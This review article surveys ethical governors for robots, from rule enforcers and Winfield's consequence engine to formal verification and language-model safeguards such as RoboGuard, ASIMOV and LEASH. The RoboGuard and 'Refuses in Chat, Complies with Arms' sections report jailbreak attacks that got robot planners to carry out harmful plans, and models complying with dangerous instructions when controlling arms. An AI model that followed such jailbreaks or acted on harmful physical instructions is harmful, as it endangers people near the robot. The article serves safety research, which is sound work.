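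This is good evidence that the software applies the nine rules as written. A rule with four true-or-false conditions has only 16 combinations, so 750 random cases should cover most situations several times. But because the expected answers come from the rules, the robot passes the test when it tells patient C to continue on a sore knee.

A test that takes its answers from a rule can't find a mistake in that rule, as the rule for starting a session illustrates. If a patient wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm, the robot is supposed to ask permission to leave the door open. But the final exception, as published, requires the robot to do nothing if it has not yet asked, so it would never ask for the first time. The team probably meant the reverse, and the version they ran may be correct.

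De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that their system effectively ensures adherence to ethical principles. They describe the robot as being in an "ethics-respectful" state when no rule is triggered, assuming that the set of rules is complete. Their conclusion follows from the test results only if one accepts that assumption and agrees with the rules.

The delay before the robot received its instruction averaged 76.1 milliseconds and never exceeded 104. Running the rules took 1.68 milliseconds on average, and processing and passing messages between components took most of the rest. A tenth of a second doesn't matter when the robot waits a minute before showing the next exercise. Dennis and Fisher similarly point out that the Parkinson's mediator has more time to reason than a robot that must prevent an accident.

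The team also tested whether larger sets of rules would slow the system down. They generated 110 artificial sets, with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. Running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so sets with twice as many clauses took about four times as long. It stayed below about 300 milliseconds for sets of up to 300 clauses. The rehabilitation robot has 23 clauses, and a published set for a car, which the team used for comparison, has about 58. Computing time is therefore unlikely to limit the system in practice. People also have to check the rules, and even with 23 clauses they can easily miss a case in which a patient needs a nurse and won't get one.

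De Sanctis and colleagues then tried the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed an exercise and, when the rule's conditions were met, asked on its screen how to continue. The prototype did not yet implement timing, so it left out the one-minute rest. The trial shows that a real robot can carry out the enforcer's instructions. It did not test the other eight rules or measure any effect on patients.

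The evidence that the rules are right comes from interviews with four academics in computing-related fields who had all published on SLEEC rules. They were well placed to find unclear wording and faulty logic, and they improved the rules. They also disagreed about principles. Two thought refusing to share a patient's data without consent protects the patient's autonomy, while another considered it a legal requirement. The team adopted the legal interpretation.

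One of the four proposed a rule that the robot encourage patients who complain of tiredness during exercise, unless they prefer to exercise in silence. Tiredness can be a symptom of low blood sugar, so whether to encourage a tired person with diabetes is a clinical question. A nurse or diabetes specialist might have raised this question, and patients could have told the team whether they wanted encouragement.

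Researchers could describe a sample of the 750 cases to nurses and patients without showing them the rules, ask what the robot should do, and compare the answers with the enforcer's output. They would probably want to remove some cases first, since random values can produce unrealistic patients. The team could then use the remaining disagreements to identify which rules to reconsider before trying the robot with patients.

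### A home assistant that can bend its rules

Rules for one rehabilitation centre may not suit a private home, where people differ more in what they want from a robot. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) cites an estimate that adapting a self-driving car to one region would take nearly 200 rules. It favours giving a robot a few rules and letting its governor break them when doing so fits an adjustable "character".

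The test case is a robot that reminds an older person to take medicine. The resident postpones the first reminder and acknowledges the next one, but the robot detects that the medicine is still there. It can report this immediately to a care worker elsewhere, record it for later review, or remind the resident again. Reporting is best for the resident's wellbeing but intrudes on their autonomy, while recording respects their autonomy but may leave them untreated. Another reminder is a compromise, though a robot that only keeps reminding has much the same result as one that only records.

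Ramanayake and Nallur's governor has two rules: the robot must not disobey the resident, and it must report a dose that the resident acknowledged but did not take. A robot that only checked these rules would report every such dose, but the governor also estimates how each option would affect wellbeing and autonomy. Expected wellbeing falls as the medicine becomes more important and as missed doses accumulate. Reporting lowers the autonomy estimate as much as disobeying an order does, and each extra reminder lowers it more than the last.

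Three numbers define the robot's character: how much it values wellbeing, how much it values autonomy, and how much risk it accepts. The more it values autonomy, the lower the autonomy score an option needs before the governor will break a rule for it. Past cases must also support the option. A practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care judged what would be acceptable in those cases, and the governor uses the judgements from the most similar ones.

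If a resident has missed one dose of a minor medicine, a governor with a high setting for autonomy could break the reporting rule and only record the missed dose, provided that similar cases support this. With a high setting for wellbeing, it might send another reminder instead. If the medicine is vital and the resident has missed several doses, the risk is higher, and a cautious robot should follow the rule and report.

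The design's weak point is its assumption that the resident meant to skip the dose, which is why it gives recording a positive score for autonomy. If she forgot, there is no decision to respect, and leaving her alone only does harm. Dennis and Fisher argue that a governor may need to find out what people want before it decides whether to intervene. Their example is a home robot that checks whether a smoker knows the risks and, if so, lets him smoke. The medicine robot could likewise ask the resident once whether she chose to skip the dose. Ramanayake and Nallur score a further reminder as reducing autonomy, but asking this question would help the robot respect her autonomy.

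Even when the refusal is deliberate, experts disagree about what to do. Winfield and colleagues describe an earlier test in which five ethicists judged a different machine's decisions, and agreement ranged from 75% to 100% depending on the subject. They disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's decision about treatment as final or try to change the patient's mind. An adjustable character makes this choice explicit, which is better than burying it in the program. But even a family that turned autonomy up to the maximum would get only the exceptions to the rules that the stored cases support, and the judgements in those cases came from a single practitioner.

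## Can a governor foresee consequences, and can its choices be proved correct?

In simple laboratory settings, a governor can predict how each action would affect the people nearby. Researchers have proved that some governors always choose the best option according to their own predictions and rankings. These proofs do not establish that the predictions or rankings are correct.

Prediction matters because a veto can't make a robot step in to prevent harm. Suppose a woman is walking towards a hole she hasn't seen, and a nearby robot's control software proposes continuing a delivery. A governor that can only veto has nothing to block, because the delivery harms nobody, and the woman falls in. The health-care governors avoid this problem with obligations such as alerting a nurse, but their designers had to anticipate each situation and write a response for it. To block the woman's path without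 such a rule, the robot must predict that she will fall if it does nothing and that she will stop or turn if it gets in her way.

### A simulator inside the robot

In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield recalls that until 2014 he believed nobody could build a robot that chose its actions on ethical grounds. He changed his mind partly because he realised that robotics laboratories already had the main component, a simulator, which engineers routinely use to test a robot's software before running it on the real machine. Winfield's group connected a simulator to the robot's own controller so that the robot could simulate each action before taking it.

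The result is the consequence engine. It contains a model of the surroundings, models of the robot and of anyone else there, and a copy of the robot's controller. For each possible action, it simulates the next few seconds and scores the outcome for the robot and for the human. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, give an example with four actions, where 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole:

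| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |

The robot then uses a short rule to choose its action. If every action is equally safe for the human, it takes one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human. In this case it moves ahead and to the right, into her path, although it would normally avoid a collision.

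If the woman will fall whatever the robot does, all her scores are 10, so the robot sensibly protects itself. The rule handles small harms less well, because any difference in the human's scores takes priority over the robot's. The robot would drop into the hole, a harm to itself that scores 10, to spare someone a bump that scores 4. That may be acceptable for a cheap robot, but less so for one that other people depend on.

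### One robot and two people in danger

The group tested the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One, named A after Isaac Asimov, had the engine. Another, called H, stood in for the human and drove straight towards a 60-centimetre square "hole" that existed only in software. H could not detect the hole, but it avoided obstacles, so A could turn it away by getting close.

The engine ran every half second. Its simulator worked about 600 times faster than real time, so each half second allowed 300 seconds of simulation, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for about 30 actions. The e-puck's onboard computer couldn't run the simulations this fast, so the group ran the engine on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi. A tracking system supplied each robot's position. The group also replaced the if-then rule with a weighted score that favoured moving A towards its goal and, more strongly, towards any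 robot in danger.

On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. With H heading for the hole, A left its route, turned H away and then continued to its goal, again in every run. The group then added another stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), written by Winfield, gives the results of 33 runs:

| Robots rescued | Runs | Share of runs |
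|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

A had time to rescue at least one of the robots, but it often reached neither because it set off towards one, detected the other and turned back. The engine decided again every half second, so it could keep reversing its choice. A did better when small differences in the starting positions or times led it to detect one robot's danger first. It then rescued that robot quickly and sometimes had time to rescue the other.

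Winfield deliberately gave A no rule for choosing between the two robots, partly because he thought ethicists rather than engineers should write such a rule. But A's worst failures came from not sticking to a choice, which is a separate problem from choosing well. Over the 33 runs, A rescued 22 of the 66 robots. If it had picked one at random in each run and kept going until that one was safe, it could have rescued at least 33 without any ethical theory about which to save.

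### The Ethical Layer on humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to NAO humanoid robots and called the governor an Ethical Layer. One NAO again stood in for the human. The system works in three steps:

1. **Generate.** The controller infers where the human is going from the direction of its gaze. It proposes walking to either of two marked places, or to one of three points on the human's expected path. It drops any point on the path that the robot can't reach before the human.
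2. **Predict.** The Ethical Layer simulates both robots walking in straight lines and stopping if they come within half a metre of each other.
3. **Evaluate.** The layer gives each option a single score and sends the robot to the best one.

The layer measures safety by the predicted final distance d, in metres, from a dangerous place:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))).

The safety value rises from about 0.08 at the dangerous place towards 1 far from it. If the human's safety is 0.75 or less, which means the human would end up within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the option's score depends only on the human's safety. Otherwise it depends on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot is obeying an order. Because the layer favours options with higher scores, someone who changed how the scores are calculated could make it act against the person it was meant to protect.

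The layer redirects the robot only if the best option leads the next best by at least 0.2, which should stop the robot changing course over trivial differences. But if two people are in equal danger, neither rescue would lead by 0.2, and the robot might carry on with its original task.

Vanderelst and Winfield tested the layer with Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which are explicit and familiar. They did not endorse the laws as a real code. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey orders unless this conflicts with protecting humans, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either duty. In four experiments, the robot avoided danger when nobody needed it, walked into danger when ordered to, intercepted a human heading for danger, and delayed obeying an order until it had intercepted the human.

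### A governor that asks for more options

In the 2017 design, the controller has to propose the rescue before the governor can approve it. Dennis and Fisher point out that the controller is therefore already using ethical considerations, which undermines the idea of keeping ethics in a separate module. The 2014 robots avoided this by considering every point on a small grid, but a robot in a house has far too many possible actions to consider them all.

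In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues solved this by adding a planner to the Ethical Layer. If every option from the controller would leave the human too close to danger, the layer requests more from the planner. The planner generates the earliest point at which the robot can intercept the human, and two points further along the path. The layer then simulates these options too.

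The group also replaced the single score with comparisons in a fixed order. The layer first compares how far each option keeps the human from danger. If two options are good enough on this measure, it compares how well they carry out any command, and then how safe they are for the robot. If they are still tied, it chooses the option with the longer wait at the interception point when the human is far from danger, and the one with the shorter walk when the human is close to it. This fixed order is easier to explain than a weighted score, and a recorder called an "ethical black box" logs each comparison.

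In one test, the human was heading for a dangerous object, and neither of the controller's two options would have stopped the human. The planner added three interception points. The layer rejected the furthest because it would have let the human get too close to the object, and picked the nearest because it kept the robot safer. The robot took longer to arrive than its simulation had predicted and met the human from the side, but the human still stopped. In another test, the group turned on the preference for a longer wait, and the spare time made up for errors in the simulation, so the robot got onto the human's path properly.

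Bremner and colleagues report one demonstration of each of five set-ups and describe these as representative of several trials, but they give no success rate. The rescuer's job was also easy, because it walked at about 4 centimetres per second and the "human" at 2. A real person walks at least fifty times faster than that "human". The planner's method of picking points suits this task, and the group acknowledges that it doesn't generalise well.

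### How model checking works

Experiments can cover only some of the situations a governor may meet. Model checking automatically searches every state a program model can reach, to prove that a stated property always holds. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis gives the small example of a robot whose decision-making program has two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is one. The property to prove is that whenever the program believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop.

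Two beliefs that can each be true or false give four cases. Suppose that the program uses the first rule that applies:

| Believes there is an obstacle | Believes there is a path | What the program does | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing | Yes |
| Yes | No | Stops | Yes |
| No | Yes | Follows the path | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Stops | Yes |

The property holds in every case, so the checker has proved it. If the programmer had listed the rules in the opposite order, the program would follow the path in the last case despite the obstacle, and the checker would report that case as a counterexample. Random testing might miss such a case in a larger program, but a model checker that finishes its search will find it.

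The property is about what the program believes. If the camera misses an obstacle, the program can drive into it without violating the property. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that we can't show that a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but we can show that it acts "for the right reasons".

### What the 2015 proof established

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to the consequence engine. They rewrote it in a form their checker could handle and gave it four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four.

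They proved that in every case

selected(a₁) ∧ fall(a₁) → fall(a₂) ∧ fall(a₃) ∧ fall(a₄),

where fall(a) means that the engine predicts the human will be in the hole after action a. If the engine selects an action that it expects to leave the human in the hole, it must expect the same of every other action. It therefore never lets the human fall when it predicts that another available action would prevent it.

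Dennis and colleagues proved a similar property for the robot. The engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every other action would also put it there or would harm the human through a fall or a collision. The robot may therefore sacrifice itself to spare someone a minor collision. They acknowledge that their language can't yet express exceptions for especially bad outcomes for the robot. The proof shows that the engine follows the priorities they gave it, including this questionable one.

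The first property also depends on how many people are present. The engine adds up the scores of all the humans to reduce the number harmed. A fall scores 10 and a collision scores 4, so three collisions total 12, and the engine would let one person fall into the hole to stop three people being bumped. The proof doesn't rule this out because each abstract action included at most one human fall and one human collision. A designer could raise the score for a fall, but would need to know how many people the robot might meet.

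The team also put the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could reach any square in one step, and two humans each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and a human. But it proved, for each human, that the human never fell in if the robot believed that they were in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

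The proved property did not ensure that both humans were safe. A second tool calculated that the first human never fell, but the second fell about 72% of the time. The robot always began by moving to a far corner, near its goal, and whenever both humans were in danger, the hole blocked its way to the second human. The property did not require a rescue in those cases because the robot had no safe path.

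The probabilities also differed greatly from those in the 2014 experiments, where the robot saved neither stand-in 42% of the time. Dennis and colleagues attributed this mainly to the crude grid, which let the robot cross the whole world in one step.

### Checking the program that runs the robot

The 2015 proof applied to a rewritten engine, so it could have missed a mistake in the robot's original code. Bremner and colleagues reduced this risk by writing the decision-making part of their Ethical Layer in Python, a common language in robotics, and building a tool that automatically translates it for the model checker. They believe theirs was the first formally verified ethical robot.

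They checked one property for each of Asimov's laws. For example, the layer may choose an option that carries out an order less well only if the alternative is worse for the human. The amount of computing grew very quickly with the number of options:

| Options compared | Assumption | States searched | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | None | Unfinished | Stopped after a week |
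| Three | Comparisons are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Without the assumption, the checker has to consider cases in which option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3, and option 3 beats option 1. No option is then best, and the program selects nothing. Real distances can't form such a circle, so excluding these cases is reasonable. If a fault elsewhere in the software produced contradictory comparisons, the proof would no longer apply. The group suggests adding a monitor to detect such comparisons while the robot is operating.

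Bremner and colleagues consider three options sufficient for checking the program because the planner adds three. But in the rescue test, the layer compared five, including two from the controller. An ordinary mathematical argument covers most of this gap, since an option that beats each of the others is the best however many there are. But that argument applies to the method, and the program check was meant to catch mistakes in coding it.

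### ETHAN, a governor for uncrewed aircraft

A governor can also rank plans without simulating them itself. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) argue that autonomous systems will inevitably face complex ethical decisions as well as choices about whether to obey a rule. Their ETHAN agent makes such decisions for an uncrewed aircraft in an emergency. They assume that normal operation is already ethical, and ETHAN takes over when an unexpected event forces the aircraft's planning software to produce new plans. The planner labels each plan with the principles that plan would break, such as "do not collide with people".

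ETHAN prefers a plan that breaks no principles to one that breaks some. If both plans break principles, it ignores those they share and compares the most serious remaining one from each plan. If these are equally serious, it prefers the plan with fewer violations.

In Dennis's example, the aircraft can turn left, turn right or continue. Turning left would damage the aircraft and airport equipment. Turning right would damage the aircraft and might hit people. Continuing risks a collision with a crewed aircraft. ETHAN ignores the damage to the aircraft when it compares the two turns, because both cause it. Damage to equipment is less serious than hitting people or colliding with a crewed aircraft, so ETHAN turns left.

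Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* that an early version of the agent behaves unethically only when it has no plan that is more ethical. Dennis describes three ways the team varied the inputs for such checks. They tried every combination of broken principles, and ETHAN always chose the least unethical plan. They changed which landing sites were available, and it landed on a road only if there was no field. They also let plans fail, and it still made the least unethical choice.

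ETHAN's ranking does not account for how likely each harm is. If the planner labels a plan as risking a collision with people, that plan ranks below one that is certain to destroy a hangar, even if the chance of hitting anyone is one in a million. A planner could omit the label for very small risks, but choosing the cut-off would then be an ethical decision outside the part that the team verified. Dennis lists reasoning about risk and uncertainty among the open questions.

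Alves, Dennis and Fisher, in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, propose an ethical agent for cars that scores plans numerically. Keeping other road users safe and keeping the passengers safe each score 10, and obeying the traffic rules scores 9. If the light is green but a pedestrian is hurrying across, the agent recommends braking, because safety scores higher than the right to drive on. If another car is also close behind, braking and driving on both score 10, so the agent hands control to the human driver.

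Handing tied decisions to the driver fits the view that people should decide real dilemmas, but the driver might have only a second or two to understand the situation. The agent is not a full governor because it only advises the driving software, which may reject its recommendation. Alves and colleagues had not yet implemented the design when they described it.

### A reusable governor

Each of these teams built a governor for its own problem, but Rafael Cardoso and colleagues wanted a general framework that designers could adapt. *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022) describes a framework with three kinds of software agent. Evidential reasoners assess the situation, an arbiter makes a decision from their evidence, and an execution agent links the decision to the system's actions. BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions, a style of programming that uses explicit rules to select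 actions based on stored beliefs and goals.

The framework can be used with more than one ethical theory. In one of its two case studies, the governor uses utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total good and harm they produce. In the other, it uses deontic logic, which represents obligations and prohibitions. A designer can therefore keep the same basic structure while changing how the arbiter decides.

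Dennis and Fisher had proposed a similar structure in 2018, with a separate evidential reasoner for each ethical concern. A consequence engine could serve as the safety reasoner, because a simulator can predict whether someone will fall into a hole. Simulation is much less helpful for judging whether a reminder to take medicine undermines a person's free will, so a governor for the home would also need other methods. Keeping the reasoners separate from the arbiter would let engineers verify the arbiter's decisions formally and test the evidence in other ways. A designer would still have to specify how the arbiter weighs a privacy warning against a safety warning.

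### Sensors, simulators and rankings

The proofs apply to the governor's decision given its inputs, and the experiments provide little evidence of how good those inputs would be outside a laboratory. In the NAO tests, overhead cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots, and the researchers told the governor which object was dangerous. A robot in someone's home would have to recognise the danger and the person for itself. Winfield wrote in 2025 that no ethical robots were in real-world use and that this seemed unlikely to change for some years.

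The simulator can be wrong even if the sensors are right. The Ethical Layer assumes that a person walks in a straight line and stops when the robot comes close. A real person might step around the robot or trip over it. The 2015 engine also looks only one action ahead, so it can't detect when a harmless move will leave the robot with only bad options. In the grid world, moving to the far corner harmed nobody at the time, but it cut the robot off from the second human.

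The ranking may also be wrong. Dennis illustrates this with a smart home that would not evacuate people in a fire. The home scores people's safety at 10 and their leaving the house at −1. It follows the principle of double effect, under which the overall balance must be positive and the home must not intend any negative consequence. In a fire, people can become safe only by leaving, so the home would have to intend their leaving as a means to safety. The principle forbids this because leaving has a negative score. One could therefore prove that the home always follows its theory, even though it would leave people in a burning house.

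Each of the home's scores looks reasonable alone, so a family could easily approve the list without noticing the problem. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that asking the people affected for their values does not guarantee that such a system is correct. In her slides, Dennis recommends also checking overriding safety concerns, legal constraints and particular scenarios. Checking the property "if there is a fire, the home tries to evacuate people" would expose the fault. Such checks may need repeating when the setting changes, a problem Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues address in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*.

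The same method could improve newer systems such as SLEEC@run.time. If someone gave a model checker the property "whenever an exercise has hurt the patient, the robot alerts the nurse", it could find the cases where the rehabilitation robot overlooks an injured patient. The designers would have to come up with that property independently of the rules, ideally by asking a nurse.

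## Can a language model serve as the governor?

A language model can do part of a governor's job. It can recognise hazards that nobody listed in advance, and several recent systems use one to judge a robot's plans before the robot acts. Tests so far don't show that a language model is reliable enough to be the only safeguard around people.

A language model can cover more situations than hand-written rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to pick up a chainsaw and cut the leg of a table. That may be fine for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing a dining table. Someone writing the rules by hand would have to anticipate dangerous tools and every job that justifies one. A language model can often determine from a description of the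 scene whether the instruction is acceptable.

Errors are less predictable and harder to trace when a language model serves as the governor. A faulty hand-written rule fails whenever its conditions recur, so someone can find the fault and correct it. A language model may judge one instruction correctly and a rewording of it wrongly, and nobody can point to the line that caused the mistake. Developers have to estimate how often the model fails by testing it on many cases, and the estimate holds only for similar cases.

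### A classifier that stops a robot arm

In the robot-arm governor of March 2026, the language model makes the whole judgement. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut built it on DistilBERT, a model from 2019, which they trained further on a labelled collection of moral descriptions called ETHICS. The model outputs a probability p that the arm's task is unsafe, and the governor then calculates a risk score:

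R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V.

The model's uncertainty, U, is 1 minus the larger of the two probabilities p and 1 − p. V is the variance of those two probabilities. The arm carries out the task only if R is below a threshold τ.

Suppose the model puts the chance that a task is unsafe at 0.8. Then U is 0.2, and V is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.18, using the sample variance, which fits the range of scores in the paper. The risk score is

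R = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.556.

The arm stops if τ is 0.5 but goes ahead if τ is 0.6. The paper never gives a value for τ, so readers can't tell whether the arm would carry out a task that is probably unsafe.

The uncertainty and variance terms hardly matter. U is largest when the model is least certain and V is largest when it is most certain, so their sum always stays between 0.075 and 0.1. R also rises whenever the classifier's probability p rises, so any threshold on R is equivalent to some threshold on p, and the governor would make the same decisions using p alone.

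On test sentences that the model had not seen in training, it gave these results:

| True label | Model's answer: acceptable | Model's answer: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 (false alarms) |
| Unsafe | 419 (missed violations) | 866 |

The model classified 2,039 of 2,782 cases correctly, or 73%. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe cases, about a third, and wrongly flagged 22% of the acceptable ones. If a robot arm received 1,000 instructions, ten of them unsafe, a governor with these error rates would let about three of the ten through and stop more than 200 harmless tasks.

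The training curves are also worrying. The model's loss, a measure of error that punishes confident mistakes heavily, fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training sentences but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on unseen ones. A model that answered "50%" every time would have a loss of about 0.69, so by the end this one was often confidently wrong. The paper says this behaviour suits a "conservative supervisory safety filter". A conservative filter would accept more false alarms to miss fewer violations, but this model's miss rate on unsafe cases is higher than its false-alarm rate on acceptable ones.

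All the sentences in this test came from the ETHICS collection, so the 73% measures how well the model judges everyday moral descriptions. For the robot arm, the researchers gave the model simulated task descriptions and reported that harmful tasks consistently scored higher, but they gave no error rate. A larger, newer model would probably judge the sentences better, though it would still be working from text alone.

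### RoboGuard turns general rules into local constraints

RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, uses the language model for a narrower task. Designers write a few general rules, the model interprets them for the robot's current surroundings, and conventional software checks the plan. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

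The robot builds a map of the places it can reach and the objects in them. If the map shows a person in region 3, for example, the model could apply the rule against harm by writing the constraint

□ ¬goto(region_3),

which means "at every step, do not go to region 3". This notation is linear temporal logic, which describes what must hold over a sequence of steps. RoboGuard joins the constraints from all the rules into one formula and converts it into an automaton, a simple machine that moves from state to state as it reads the steps of a plan. If the plan leaves the automaton in an accepting state, the robot may carry it out. If not, RoboGuard falls back on behaviour that satisfies the constraints.

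The language model inside RoboGuard receives only the rules, the list of things the robot can do, and the map. People can write prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, but here such a prompt reaches the planner and not the governor, because the governor's model never receives the user's request.

The researchers proved that the checking step always produces a plan that satisfies the constraints. Like the proofs about the consequence engine, this proof assumes that the inputs are correct. If the model fails to write a constraint, the software cannot enforce it, and this caused the failures in the experiments. In some cases the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

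The team's tests used a planner and a governor that both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They chose seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, and wrote ten versions of a request for each. They tried all 70 requests in three types of simulated surroundings, giving 210 trials for each method of attack.

| How the attacker made the request | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
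|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard wording designed to defeat safety training | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated search for wording that works | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated search with full access to RoboGuard's workings | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The fall from 92% to below 2.5% is large, and the governor held up fairly well even when the attacker had access to its internals. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it, though with so few trials the true success rate could still be about 8%. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks, but ten are too few to reveal much about false alarms.

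The result depends on the model's ability to reason about the rules. When the team made the model write constraints without first working through them step by step, attacks in the office building succeeded 12.8% of the time, up from 4.3%. When the team also made the model's output more random, the rate rose to 25.7%.

RoboGuard also depends on the map, so it would not protect a person whom the robot's sensors missed. In one demonstration, the team told the robot to find a person and run into them. No person was on the map at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard generated a new constraint and blocked the approach.

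### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put into a model's prompt. In AutoRT, an earlier Google DeepMind system for directing many robots, people wrote the rules by hand, and a language model rejected proposed tasks that broke them. The constitution works as a governor only when a separate check like this applies it, because a planner that merely has the rules in its prompt can still propose tasks that break them.

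Sermanet and colleagues thought a hand-written list would miss too many rare dangers, so they generated rules from data. They started with real images from homes and offices. A model suggested a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it to the picture. The model then wrote acceptable and unacceptable instructions for the new scene, along with rules to exclude the unacceptable ones. Other cases came from hospital injury reports.

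These cases became the ASIMOV benchmark, which is unrelated to DARPA's programme of the same name. A model judges whether an instruction is undesirable, and the researchers compare its answers with people's. With a generated constitution, the model agreed with people up to 84.3% of the time, more than with human-written constitutions or with none. Automatic amendments, which added exceptions and made rules more general, raised agreement for one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%.

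At 84.3% agreement, the model and the human labels differ on about one instruction in six. Some of those differences may be reasonable, since people disagree about what is undesirable. The generated constitutions may have had an advantage over the human-written ones, because the same process produced both the rules and the questions.

People can read a constitution and change it, and a model can cite it. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro identifies a violation, cites the rule about fire hazards and suggests turning the stove off first. Such an explanation is much more useful to an inspector than a risk score. But the model still interprets each rule in each scene, so a clearly written rule doesn't guarantee a predictable decision.

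A second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, followed in 2025. In *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues test whether models understand simple facts about physical safety, such as that a robot should not hand hot coffee to a child. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the questions include how severe the most likely injury from a given action would be. The benchmark also covers danger in videos and the limits of particular robot bodies, such as how much force they may use.

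*ARC* (2026) reports that every leading model tested broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to combine a robot's limits with physics and images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all now more than a year old. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), treats industrial reliability standards for safety functions as a goal that such models had not yet reached.

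Newer models do better. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's July 2026 model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Results with the models of autumn 2026

Robots that run on current models need some check. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google five harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of such requests in ordinary text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the type of control. Six of the models then controlled a real robot's grippers and refused in 18% of 612 trials. In the 174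 runs where a model followed the burner instruction, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these dangers in text.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts a learned governor on robots of this kind. The governor checks the task before planning starts, each action before it runs, and two operations that may be irreversible, opening the gripper and pouring. For each check, a "decision model" looks at the camera images and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The model is fast because, unlike a chatbot, it writes no text. LEASH blocks a task or action that scores 0.5 or less. It is most lenient with the operations that may be irreversible, which it blocks only at 0.3 or less.

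The team tested it on 92 simulated tasks, each run three times, and 13 tasks with a real arm and harmless props. They counted near misses as harm, for instance carrying a knife over someone's hand. These are some of the results:

| Planner and setting | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
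| GPT-6.1 Sol, simulated | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, simulated | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, simulated | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, real arm | 23.1% | 0% | 53.8% | 84.6% |
| Grok 4.7, real arm | 76.9% | 38.5% | 23.1% | 53.8% |

Harm fell for every planner, and safe success rose. Each figure for the real arm comes from only 13 runs, so even a planner with no harmful runs could have a true harm rate of up to about 20%.

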